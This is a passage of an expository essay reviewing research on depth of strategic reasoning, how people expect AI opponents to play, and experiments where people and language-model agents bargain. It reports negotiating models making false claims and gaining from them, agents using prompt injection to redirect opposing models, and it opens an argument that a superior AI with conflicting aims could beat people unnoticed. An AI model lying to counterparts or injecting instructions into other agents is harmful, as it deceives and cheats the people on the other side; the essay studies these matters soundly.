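- Limited Bidding, in which each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and plays one in each of five rounds. The higher token wins the round, and a player can use each token only once.

The agents played each version of rock–paper–scissors 20 times in a row against the same opponent, and Limited Bidding 50 times. They began by playing at depth 0 and switched to a deeper model when its predictions were correct and those of the shallower models weren't. They also differed in learning speed, which is how much weight an agent gives to the latest round. An agent with a speed of 0 never updates its beliefs, and one with a speed of 1 expects the opponent to repeat its last move.

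| Match | Result in most of the games |
|---|---|
| Depth 1 against depth 0 | A clear advantage for the deeper agent, which won almost every round of rock–paper–scissors if both learned fast |
| Depth 2 against depth 1 | A clear but slightly smaller advantage |
| Depth 3 against depth 2 | A small advantage, and a loss in some conditions |
| Depth 4 against depth 3 | Almost no advantage |

In all three versions of rock–paper–scissors, when a depth-4 agent played a depth-3 agent, the faster learner usually won. In Limited Bidding, these matches usually ended in a tie. The deeper agents did about as well against opponents several levels below them as against opponents one level below.

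Ordinary rock–paper–scissors has only three options, so a fourth model can't add a new prediction. De Weerd and colleagues suspected that this might explain why a third layer gave only a small advantage, but the advantage was also small when they checked games with five options.

One explanation is that the shallower agent becomes hard to predict once it loses track of its opponent. A depth 3 agent and its depth 2 opponent both work their way up until they are playing at depth 2. The opponent only has models of players up to depth 1, so none of its predictions are now correct. It loses confidence in all of them and goes back to depth 0. The depth 3 agent responds by playing at depth 1, which the opponent can predict, so the opponent regains confidence and moves up again. The opponent never works out what the deeper agent is doing, but it changes strategy so often that the deeper agent struggles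 to exploit it.

A player who picks rock, paper and scissors at random gives a deeper opponent nothing to model. De Weerd and colleagues found that deeper reasoning also helped less in the version where each option loses to two others. An opponent in that version may have two equally good replies, and reasoning about her thoughts will not reveal which one she will pick.

Depth of reasoning had a different effect in the 2015 paper's negotiations. Each player starts in the middle of a board of coloured squares and wants to reach a goal that the other player doesn't know. Every step uses up a chip of the right colour, and the players take turns proposing chip swaps until one accepts or gives up. Both can gain from a good swap, but each also wants to gain more than the other.

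Two depth 0 agents often reached good deals. But each got more by adjusting less to its partner, and if neither adjusted at all, they repeated incompatible demands until the negotiation failed. Replacing one of them with a depth 1 agent prevented this failure and left both better off, but the depth 0 agent got the larger share. It did best when it never adjusted, and the depth 1 agent had to give up more to reach a deal.

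A second layer removed this disadvantage. Depth 2 agents generally did better than depth 1 partners, whoever made the first offer, and two depth 2 agents divided the gains about equally. De Weerd and colleagues didn't test depths above 2 in these longer negotiations. In their earlier simulations of one-shot offers in the same game, depths above 2 brought no additional advantage, and *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) reported the same for agents that trade with each other.

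In other simulations, deeper reasoners kept their advantage. De Weerd and colleagues mention work by Michael Franke and Paolo Galeazzi in which every level still had an advantage over the one below it across randomly generated games. Marie Devaine and colleagues had agents of different depths compete at hide-and-seek, and only the deepest kind survived. When the agents had to coordinate instead, the population settled at two-thirds depth 2 and one-third depth 1.

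In 2022, de Weerd and his coauthors found that deeper agents had a bigger advantage in negotiations where more features of the environment changed over time, because agents that rely on past behaviour predict badly in those conditions. So the small returns beyond depth 2, which were found in a few simple games with one way of building agents, shouldn't be taken as a general law.

### Depth against accuracy

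An agent can reason further than its opponent and still choose badly, because what matters is whether its model of that opponent is right. Suppose that Emil has mostly chosen paper in rock–paper–scissors. Nora expects him to do it again, so she is about to choose scissors. The table shows what happens if Emil gives her credit for more and more reasoning:

| What Emil thinks Nora expects from him | What he thinks she will choose | His choice | Result against scissors |
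|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Scissors | Rock | Emil wins |
| Rock, because he will predict her scissors | Paper | Scissors | Tie |
| Scissors, because he will predict her paper | Rock | Paper | Nora wins |
| Paper, because he will predict her rock | Scissors | Rock | Emil wins |

Each row takes two more layers of reasoning than the one above it. Emil does best in the first row, where he is exactly one step ahead of Nora. In the last row he wins by luck, because he predicts Nora's choice correctly but is mistaken about her reasons. The same thing happened with real people in the 11–20 game, where a request of 15 went two steps too far and earned less against the Tel Aviv students than a request of 17. The equilibrium player who loses the guessing game makes a similar mistake.

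Depth still has an advantage that accuracy can't replace. A deep reasoner who learns that her opponent is shallow can play as if she were only one layer deeper than the opponent, but a shallow reasoner can't add layers to match a deeper opponent. In the negotiation game, depth 2 agents did exactly as well against depth 0 partners as depth 1 agents did, because they could tell from their partners' behaviour that they didn't need the second layer.

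De Weerd and colleagues' agents all assumed that their opponents learned at the same speed as they did, which was usually false. In ordinary rock–paper–scissors, the mistake did them little harm. In Limited Bidding, and in the game where each option beats two others, depth 1 agents scored noticeably higher when the assumption was true, though they usually won either way. In the negotiations, depth 2 agents facing depth 1 partners did no better when the assumption was true. At least in these games, correctly judging how far the opponent reasons seems to have mattered more than getting details such as learning speed right.

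Alon and colleagues' sender had a depth of only 1, and its success depended on a very accurate model of one particular receiver. A much deeper sender that overestimated the receiver would have expected it to see through the trick, and so would have had no reason to try it. That sender might have made fairer offers and earned less.

Chess programs are an older example. Albrecht and Stone describe how programmers originally had them choose the move that works best against a perfect opponent. From the 1980s onwards, researchers recognised that real players have limits, and that a program can do better against a player if it accounts for his particular limits than if it assumes he will always find the best reply.

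## What people expect of AI opponents and how those opponents play

A person playing against an AI system has to estimate her opponent's limits, as chess programmers do, but usually with much less information. She has watched people make decisions all her life, but she has probably never seen a chatbot play a game of strategy, and this year's chatbot may play differently from last year's.

Economists have had people play against computers for more than fifty years, mostly because a programmed opponent lets them control one side of the game. March (2019) reviewed 90 of these experiments in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, which was published in a journal in 2021 as *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence*. When computers replace human opponents, people often act more selfishly and come closer to the choices recommended in game theory. In games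 where players can pay into a common pool, they pay in about half as much when the other players are computers. In one market experiment, prices strayed half as far from an asset's true value when a participant knew that all the other traders were programs following the equilibrium strategy.

People often learn to exploit computer players, including some that adapt to them. But in one kind of market, sophisticated trading programs earned more than the human traders. In a game between competing firms, people beat several learning programs but couldn't beat a very simple one that imitated others.

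Most of these experimenters told participants in detail how the computer would play, so participants didn't have to guess. March notes that people tend to underestimate how rational other people are, and leaves open whether they will overestimate or underestimate how rational AI is. To find out, researchers have to let people play against an AI system whose choices they must predict for themselves.

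### Students against two chatbots

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, ran such an experiment in April 2024 with 72 university students, none recruited from the economics department. Each student first played six versions of the guessing game against other students, including one with three players, p = 2/3 and a prize of £3. Later, each student played that version against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody learned any results until the end.

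| | Against two students | Against ChatGPT and Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Average number | 29 | 23 |
| Average number without the zeros | 30.5 | 27.2 |
| Students who chose 0 | 4.2% | 15.3% |

The difference between the averages is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). Half of the students chose a lower number against the models than against people, by an average of 18 points, but more than a third chose a higher number, by an average of about 7. Much of the overall difference comes from the eleven students who chose 0 against the models, when only three had done so against people. Undergraduates who faced graduate students in economics changed their choices in a similar way, with about one in ten jumping to 0 or very close to it.

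Afterwards, the students explained their choices against the models. Six of the eleven who chose 0 wrote that the models could reason their way to 0, or knew it from similar tasks. Four others expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would choose 0 and share the prize. One student thought the models would cooperate at least with each other.

Cooperation is an odd reason for choosing 0. The total prize is £3 however many people win it, so the group gains nothing by tying. The three players would also tie if they all chose 25, or any other number. Barak and Costa-Gomes infer that these students must have noticed that when everyone chooses 0, nobody gains by switching to another number.

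### What the models had chosen

In February 2024, Barak and Costa-Gomes described the game to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 and asked each for a number. Both chose 50, the average choice at level 0. Claude's answer presented 50 as a balance between going too high and too low. ChatGPT's answer cited the "centipede game", which is a different game.

The students therefore overestimated the models. In a group of three, the number that exactly hits the target is 4/7 of the average of the other two numbers. A student who chose 23 for this reason expected the models to average about 40. The same calculation for the games between students gives an expected average of about 51, but the students averaged 29. If the students ignored their own effect on the average, the expected averages are about 35 for the models and 44 for the students. Either way, the students on average underestimated one another and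 overestimated the models. The best number against two players who choose 50 is 28.6, so the students' average of 29 against one another would have been almost perfect against the models.

But overestimating the models did not hurt the students' results. Suppose a student chooses x, which is below 50, and both models choose 50. The target is two-thirds of (100 + x)/3, which is 22.2 + 0.22x. She wins if the target is closer to x than to 50, meaning it is below their midpoint, 25 + 0.5x. This is true for every x from 0 to just below 50.

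| Student's number | Target | She misses by | The models miss by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 27.8 | She wins £3 |
| 23 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 22.7 | She wins £3 |
| 29 | 28.7 | 0.3 | 21.3 | She wins £3 |
| 49 | 33.1 | 15.9 | 16.9 | She wins £3 |
| 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | All three share |
| 60 | 35.6 | 24.4 | 14.4 | The models share |

A student who believed that ChatGPT had reasoned through infinitely many steps, and so chose 0, earned the same £3 as one who guessed exactly what it would do. This result depends on the group being small. If a student chose 0 against four models that chose 50, the target would be 26.7, and she would lose because she would miss it by 26.7 and the models by only 23.3.

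### How much weight the result can bear

Every student played against people first and against the models later. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2003 experiment by Weber, which found that people tend to choose lower numbers as they play more rounds, even without learning any results. So some students may have chosen lower numbers against the models simply because they had thought about the game for longer.

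Barak and Costa-Gomes checked whether the order of the games affected their results. In three of their four sessions, the three-player game against people came fourth or fifth, after the students had had some practice. In the other session it came first. When they left that session out, the difference between the average numbers chosen against people and against the models fell from 6 points to 4.1 and was no longer significant (p = 0.153, with 54 students). The session they left out must therefore have had a difference of roughly 10 to 14 points, as one would expect if practice lowers the numbers. In the remaining sessions, the share of students choosing 0 still rose from 5.6% against people to 16.7% against the models (p = 0.066), but this is a change from three students to nine.

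The report of the experiment also contains some inconsistencies. The main text and the wording shown to students describe a three-player game, but an appendix labels it a two-player game. The label is probably a mistake, but the difference matters because 0 is weakly dominant only with two players. One version of the instructions also introduced ChatGPT in a confusing way, telling students that their opponents were "participants from this session" and then asking them to suppose that these were language models.

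The least secure claim is that the strongest reasoners were mainly responsible for the shift. Barak and Costa-Gomes put 12 students in this group, but their statistical test compares 17 students with the other 55. They also attribute four of the eleven zeros to the group in one passage and at least six in another.

When shown eight opponents' numbers, 59 of the 72 students found a best response, so most could do the arithmetic. Their choices against the models therefore probably partly reflect what they expected, but the experiment is too small to estimate how much people in general change their play when they face an AI system.

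### How language models choose numbers

The two models' choice of 50 was typical of early language models. Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, had several types of model play the guessing game against each other and placed their reasoning between level 0 and level 1, below that of people in earlier experiments. When the models played repeatedly, their numbers moved towards the equilibrium, much as people's do.

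Later models chose lower numbers. Alekseenko and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 16 versions of the game, each copied from an earlier experiment with people. The researchers described the opponents to the model, asked for a number, collected 50 answers at a time, and gave no feedback. The models changed their numbers sensibly when the rules or the opponents changed, and generally chose lower numbers than the people in the original experiments.

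According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models chose numbers close to 0 against people at a game theory conference, and much higher ones against first-year undergraduates. Even so, they overestimated how logically both groups would play, and so played "too smart" and lost. No people took part, so these losses come from comparing the models' choices with results recorded years earlier. For example, the target among Nagel's students was about 24.5, so a model that reasoned four steps and chose 9.9 would have lost to every student who chose a number between 10 and 39.

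The students expected more reasoning from ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 than they got. Similarly, the models of 2024 and 2025 chose as if people reasoned further than they do.

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, also varied the description of the opponents. Over 4,200 trials, the prompt told the model that it was playing against humans, other AI models, or AI models like itself. Kim interprets the results as a sign of self-awareness and infers from them the ranking in the title. A simpler possible explanation is that people have written a lot about how badly other people play this game, and a model trained on that text could choose a higher number against humans without any view of itself.

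The models' results in the two-player game suggest that their low numbers don't come from a full understanding of the rules. All five models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested failed to identify 0 as the dominant strategy in that game. People do badly too. Even at academic conferences on decision-making, only 37% of the audience chose 0 in Grosskopf and Nagel's sessions. But a model that could work through many layers of reasoning about a large group should have found the two-player game easy, because choosing 0 there doesn't require predicting what the other player will do.

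How far models reason also varies from game to game, as it does for people. Alekseenko and colleagues mention work by Gao and others in which language models reasoned fewer steps than people in the 11–20 game. But when Kader and Lee repeated Costa-Gomes and Crawford's two-person guessing games with models trained to reason at length before answering, the models took about three steps on average, while people took fewer than two.

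### Opponents from level 0 to level 9

Researchers who test language models on famous games can't easily tell reasoning from memory. Economists have published results from the guessing game since the 1990s and from the 11–20 game since 2012, and the models have presumably trained on much of that writing. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) cites studies in which models kept choosing the familiar strategy even after researchers changed the payoffs to make it a mistake.

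They therefore designed games in which the published answers are wrong. In their version of the 11–20 game, players ask for 50 to 70, and the large bonus goes to whoever asks for exactly two less than the opponent. A player who follows the usual advice to undercut by one gets only a small bonus. In another game, five players sit in a ring and each asks for a number from 1 to 20. A player gets a bonus of 10 if she asks for exactly three less than her left-hand neighbour, or 3 if she asks for exactly seven more than her right-hand neighbour. Starting from 20, the best responses run 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13. A player who keeps subtracting three goes wrong at the fourth step.

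In all four games, each level up to at least 9 has its own number, so a model's choice shows exactly how many steps of reasoning it took. In the standard game, by comparison, two different chains of reasoning lead to 22. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4 each faced opponents from level 0 to level 9. Against a level 6 opponent, for example, the right answer is the level 7 choice.

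In one condition, the prompt described how far the opponent reasoned. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past choices, which included some random error, and had to work out the opponent's level. The table shows how often the models made exactly the right choice, from the worst of the four models to the best. The figures for past choices come from the version with the least random error, where the opponent's level could be identified from those choices.

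| Game | Told the opponent's level | Shown 30 past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49% to 91% | 81% to 91% |
| All-pay auction, where losers also pay their bids | 54% to 93% | 10% to 18% |
| Demand game, where two players claim shares of 20 | 49% to 88% | 1% to 3% |
| Ring of five players | 41% to 87% | 55% to 66% |

The models were generally good at long chains of reasoning when they knew how many steps to take. Very few people in the laboratory took more than three steps, while Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro could usually follow chains of nine or ten. Gemma 4 tended to fail only at nine and ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every game in the first column because, although its individual best responses were correct, it usually stopped one step short beyond level 4. If answers one level off count as correct, it scores between 91% and 100%.

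When the models had to judge the opponent from its record, most did much worse in three of the games, and the models almost never succeeded in the demand game. One best response is enough against a level 0 opponent, but the models took several steps too many, even though their written reasoning had identified the opponent correctly. Against level 9 opponents, they again identified the opponent almost exactly but usually fell back on the level 0 choice.

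The models did better when they mentioned in their written reasoning what the opponent might expect them to do. DeepSeek v4 Pro did this in two-thirds of the trials and was right in 21% of them, compared with 10% of the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it in only 6% of trials, but was right in 40% of those, compared with 19% of the rest. The models weren't assigned to reason this way, so the trials in which they did may have been easier for some other reason.

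Zhang and Sarkar used only artificial opponents that followed the level-k model, and real people are less consistent. The experiment still separates the ability to reason many steps ahead from the ability to judge how many steps an opponent reasons, which are easy to confuse. A model may be able to reason further than any person and still be poor at judging how far a particular person reasons.

### Too low, too high or wrong in kind

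Students overestimated ChatGPT and Claude in 2024, but other experiments suggest that people don't always rate AI highly, or even treat it differently from a human opponent. In *Not Yet* (2026), Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues invited volunteers to enter three tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players with equal resources divide them among several battlefields. In these tournaments, each player spread 100 campaign trips over nine states. Whoever made more trips to a state won it, and whoever won more states won the match.

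About 200 people entered each tournament. In the first, they played only one another. The second added a few strategies written by language models, and the third had 207 strategies from models and 207 from people. People could enter a different strategy each time, but most changed little. The most successful pattern was to concentrate on five states and spread the remaining trips over the other four. The share of people who did this was 55% in the first tournament, 50% in the second and 48% in the third. Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people based their choices on the rules and treated the models much like human competitors.

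People took all of the top ten places in every tournament. In the third, people won an average of 4.63 states per match and the models won 4.37. Many of the models' entries were close to an even split, which is easy to beat, and the models relied heavily on numbers ending in 0, 1 or 2.

The models' average covers 26 models, some of them tiny, and their scores varied widely. The published scores imply that in the third tournament the average human entry got about 238 of a possible 413 points and the average model entry about 175. But Gemini 2.5 Pro (294), Grok 4 (291), GPT-5 (277) and o3 (268) all averaged more than the human entries. Someone who treated every model as an ordinary human competitor therefore expected too little of the best models and too much of the weakest.

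This had little effect on how well people did, since the strategy that won the first tournament also won the second and came fourth in the third. Entrants also had little reason to work out a separate strategy for each tournament, because the prizes were mostly signed copies of a popular science book. The result is good evidence that people don't automatically adjust to AI opponents, but weaker evidence of what they would do with more at stake.

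People may also judge an AI system's abilities fairly and still behave differently towards it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played cooperation games with a person or an AI partner. Participants cooperated less with AI partners than with people. The researchers had thought participants might mistrust the AI partners, but they did not. An experimenter who saw only their choices might have concluded that they expected AI to be selfish.

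The students who chose 0 were wrong about the models in kind as well as in degree. They expected the models to be either textbook players who would find the equilibrium or partners who would want to share the prize, and both seemed easy to predict. People sometimes find strong human opponents easier to predict too. In an experiment by Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper that Alekseenko and colleagues describe, 72% of participants felt they could predict a game theorist better than a granny.

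Language models don't fit the expectation that AI will choose close to 0 very well. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 chose the middle of the scale based on faulty reasoning, and the models of 2025 adjusted their numbers to how their opponents were described. The expectation was badly wrong in April 2024, but it would have been less wrong a year later, when the models chose lower numbers than people do. None of these experiments paid people to play the guessing game against a model that reasons further than they do, which is where underestimating the model would lose them the most money.

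## Bargaining with AI agents: the experiments so far

Players in a guessing game choose once, in silence, for a fixed prize. Two people negotiating over a price or a contract exchange offers, and each offer reveals some information. They can give reasons, bluff and threaten to leave. Each also knows the worst deal she would accept, which the other would like to know. Both can gain from an agreement, because either can refuse one that leaves her worse off.

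A more sophisticated negotiator can therefore learn more from what the other side says and better influence what the other side believes about her. The weaker party can still walk away from a bad deal, but only if she recognises it.

### Two secret limits

A reservation price is the lowest price a seller would accept or the highest a buyer would pay. It depends on what that person would do if the talks failed. Suppose Rosa is selling a van and a dealer has offered her €6,000, so she won't take less than that. Martin can buy an equally good van elsewhere for €9,000, so he won't pay more than that. Any price in between leaves both better off than walking away. Their combined gain is always €3,000, and the price only decides how they split it. At €7,500 they gain €1,500 each.

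Neither of them knows the other's limit. Suppose Martin has time for one last offer, and bids €100 more than what he believes to be Rosa's limit:

| Martin's guess at Rosa's limit | His offer | What Rosa does | Martin gains | Rosa gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | €5,100 | Sells to the dealer | €0 | €0 |
| €6,000 | €6,100 | Accepts | €2,900 | €100 |
| €7,000 | €7,100 | Accepts | €1,900 | €1,100 |
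| €8,000 | €8,100 | Accepts | €900 | €2,100 |

If Martin guesses too high, he loses a euro for every euro of error. If he guesses too low, he loses the whole deal, so when he is unsure he should bid on the high side. Say he thinks Rosa's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from €5,000 to €8,000. Then his average gain from an offer of x is

(9,000 − x) × (x − 5,000) / 3,000

which is largest when x is 7,000. Rosa gets €1,000 more than she would have settled for, purely because Martin doesn't know her limit.

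Rosa can do better by lying about the dealer's offer. If she claims it was €7,000 and Martin believes her, he now places her limit between €7,000 and €8,000, and his best offer rises to €8,000, which doubles her gain. The simulated sender in the ultimatum game did something similar with its generous first offer. A more sceptical Martin would realise that Rosa would have made the same claim if the dealer had offered less, and would ignore it.

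### Gains that both sides can miss

Negotiations often cover more than a price. Suppose an employer would gain €5,000 if a new recruit started in June instead of September, and the earlier start would cost the recruit €2,000. If she agrees to June for an extra €3,500 in pay, both are €1,500 better off. But they can find this trade only if each learns what matters to the other, and a recruit who admits that June would cost her only €2,000 may not get the €3,500.

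People miss many trades that would benefit both sides. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studies groups who trade chips with the help of an AI advisor, coach or delegate. Its baseline is earlier groups without AI, who achieved only 54% of the possible gain because they preferred cautious, fair-looking one-for-one swaps. Trained negotiators do better. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), 23 pairs of students at the end of a business-school negotiation course settled the terms of a job offer, and the average pair achieved 87% of the largest possible joint gain. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96% on the same task. Some other models did worse than the students, including Claude Opus 4.5 with 80%.

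### People against language models

One of the largest experiments in which people bargained with a language model is Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*. They recruited 3,405 people through an online marketplace for small jobs to play against Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model of that year. There were three kinds of game:

- Dividing a sum of money. The players take turns to propose a split, and in most versions the money loses value with each round.
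- Haggling over a price. Buyer and seller take turns to name one, and in some versions neither knows what the product is worth to the other.
- Persuasion. In each of 20 rounds, a seller who knows whether a product is good tries to talk a buyer into paying a fixed price for it.

Shapira and colleagues adjusted the results for differences between the games and compared people's gains with those of Gemini 1.5 Flash in the same role. A positive number means that people did better:

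| Game | Role | People's gain compared with the model's |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing money | Makes the first offer | +6.6 |
| Dividing money | Receives the first offer | −17.1 |
| Haggling | Seller | −26.6 |
| Haggling | Buyer | −14.5 |
| Persuasion | Seller | +20.5 |
| Persuasion | Buyer | +54.8 |

People did worse than all thirteen models in the study at haggling, where the other side's limit matters most, but better than all of them at persuasion.

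When players divided money, the link between the first offer and the model's final payoff depended on who made the offer. In theory, if both players lose 10% of the value with each round and both reason perfectly, the first player offers to keep about 53% and the other accepts at once. When the model made the first offer to a person, the size of the offer had a correlation of 0.63 with the model's final payoff. When a person made the first offer to a model, the correlation was only 0.18. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to judge later numbers by the first one mentioned. The correlation would also be high if people simply accepted the model's first offer, since the offer would then equal the payoff.

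The stakes were small, with total payments of about 66 cents per player. The instruction screens that Shapira and colleagues reproduce call the opponent "Bob" and don't mention a language model. The games therefore measure how well people bargain with a model, but provide little evidence about what people expect from one. In the 2002 bargaining experiment, by contrast, the players knew they were facing robots.

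Zhu, Cui and colleagues used stronger players on both sides, pairing students who had just finished a negotiation course with GPT-5. In the first exercise the students sold a property to GPT-5, negotiating only over price in up to six rounds of messages. Across 68 sessions the students got 39.7% of the joint gain and GPT-5 got 60.3%. If the joint gain were €3,000, as with the van, GPT-5 would have taken about €1,800.

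In the second exercise, the students negotiated a job offer with several terms. They received coaching on this kind of negotiation just beforehand and did the exercise as a take-home assignment. They got 53.8% of the gain and the model got 46.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 40 sessions (p = 0.27).

The property result is the clearest sign in these experiments that a language model can beat trained people at bargaining. But the students always sold and the model always bought, so if the exercise favoured buyers, some of the model's lead came from its role. In the job exercise, where students played both roles, the lead disappeared, though the coaching or the type of negotiation could also explain that.

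In half of the property sessions, GPT-5 had an added program that tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round. Its average share rose, but by too little to rule out chance (p = 0.21). The gain should have been much larger if GPT-5's weakness were reading its opponent. In negotiations between models, the same program helped weaker models much more than strong ones.

The models also made false claims, as Rosa did. Zhu, Cui and colleagues had language models judge transcripts of negotiations between models, and checked these judgements against human ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a lie rate of 23% when negotiating several terms and 50% when negotiating only a price. When price is the only issue, most arguments concern costs, deadlines and rival offers, which the other side can't check. Models that lied more than their opponents got larger shares, by about two percentage points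 for a typical difference in lying.

None of these experiments tested people against models newer than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Zhu, Cui and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro only against other models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 negotiations among nine models, including those two, but no people took part. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), 216 people and several models played the same chip-trading games from the same starting positions, but people and models never played each other.

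### Being taken for an AI

People's offers to an AI system also depend on what they think it will accept and whether they care if it gets a fair share. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied these reactions by having 2,234 people, in groups of three, divide 12 points over ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", although all were people, and players did not see their own labels.

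In groups with both labels, players whom the others saw as AI earned about 18% less per round (£0.73 compared with £0.88). They were part of the final agreement slightly less often (83.5% of rounds compared with 88.2%), but most of the gap arose because they received less when they were included. The gap also appeared in agreements that all three players accepted.

The difference appeared in the opening offers. On average, players labelled "Human" who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the supposed AI, leaving 6.3 for themselves. The gap in earnings didn't clearly shrink over the ten rounds, and it was about as large when the instructions described the AI as bargaining on behalf of a person. People who send an AI agent to negotiate for them may therefore get worse deals.

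The players may have made low offers because they expected an AI to settle for less or because they thought it deserved less. Godazgar and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. Neither belief suggests that the players were wary of a superior bargainer. Such a bargainer might have exploited their low opening offers, but every participant was an ordinary person, so the experiment can't show how much worse the players would have done as a result of either belief.

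### Stronger agents against weaker ones

When both sides use AI agents, researchers can vary the strength of each agent and measure the effect in money. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Automated but Risky Game* with nine models and 100 real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Both agents knew the list price. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer knew its budget. The budgets ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the list price.

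To put a price on weakness, Zhu, Sun and colleagues took DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three older or smaller models as the weak ones. They compared the 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed:

| Buyer | Seller | Discount from the list price | Change in average price compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
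| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

A weak seller lost much more than a weak buyer, partly because it had more to lose in this game. Even a strong buyer got only 6.1% off the list price from a strong seller, so a weak buyer had little discount to lose unless it paid more than the list price. A weak seller could give away its whole profit. Zhu, Sun and colleagues describe the last column as a loss of earnings, but the figures are changes in price. Since the seller's costs stay the same, its profit must have fallen by a larger percentage.

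Some buyers paid more than the list price. The instructions told them not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but sellers often asked for it early on, and many buyers answered. The seller then based its offers on that budget, even when it exceeded the list price, and the buyer accepted. For an agent that will spend its whole budget, the budget works like a reservation price, and these buyers revealed theirs. Agents with large budgets also bargained less hard. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest.

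The weakest models also broke their own price limits. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget as a buyer in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. Some of the apparent losses to stronger opponents were therefore failures to follow instructions or compare two numbers, which reasoning more deeply about the opponent would not have fixed.

The instructions people write for their agents can matter too. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*) ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times over a chair, a lease and a job. They all ran on GPT-4o mini, so the competition compared instructions rather than models.

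Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached agreement more often but got less from the deals they made, while dominant agents got more from theirs. In the lease and job negotiations, where a good agreement could benefit both sides, the warm agents still earned more overall because they made more deals. Measuring only how completed deals were split would have made warmth look like a disadvantage.

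A few methods had no human equivalent. One was prompt injection, in which an agent's message contains text meant to make the opposing model follow new instructions. An agent that succeeds at this doesn't need to estimate the other side's limit.

### Whether the people represented notice

In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had AI agents trade its employees' real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Each volunteer had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's chat system for a week without consulting anyone. In the version whose deals were carried out, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

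Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each volunteer had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The volunteers didn't know this.

In the mixed markets, people whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals than people whose agent was Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences compare with a median price of only $12. In two versions of the market, the same person sold a broken folding bicycle to the same buyer, for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

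These estimates compare the same items, but the agents chose whom to deal with. Anthropic notes that if Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the figures overstate its skill at haggling. A person whose agent has to do both bears the loss in either case.

The volunteers' instructions made little difference. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. Buyers who gave the same instruction didn't pay less. In the competition, by contrast, how an agent behaved affected its results. The entrants had days to test and refine their instructions, while Anthropic's volunteers gave theirs in an interview of under ten minutes.

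After the trading, the volunteers saw the results of all four markets and rated them, still without knowing which model had represented them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. They were slightly more satisfied with Opus, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.38). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

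Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this. The rankings are less clear, because they favoured Opus 17 to 11, and a group of 28 is too small to rule out a moderate preference. The volunteers were also ranking whole bundles of goods, and someone who got a snowboard she wanted may not care about three dollars.

Participants had more information than most customers would. The owner of a bicycle, for example, could see that it had sold for $65 in one market and $38 in another. Someone who uses one agent in one market sees a single price and doesn't learn what a stronger agent would have got.

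## The argument from limited reasoning to superior AI

The volunteers in Anthropic's market who had the weaker agent lost a few dollars per item and mostly couldn't tell. An AI system that was far better at strategy than any person, and that wanted something people didn't want, might do the same on a much larger scale. The research on limited reasoning seems to support this worry, through an argument in five steps:

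1. People predict an opponent by running their own reasoning and crediting the opponent with less of it.
2. A strategically superior AI reasons in ways that people cannot run.
3. So people mispredict its moves.
4. Where interests conflict, mispredicting its moves costs them.
5. So they lose without seeing it coming.

### The argument at its strongest

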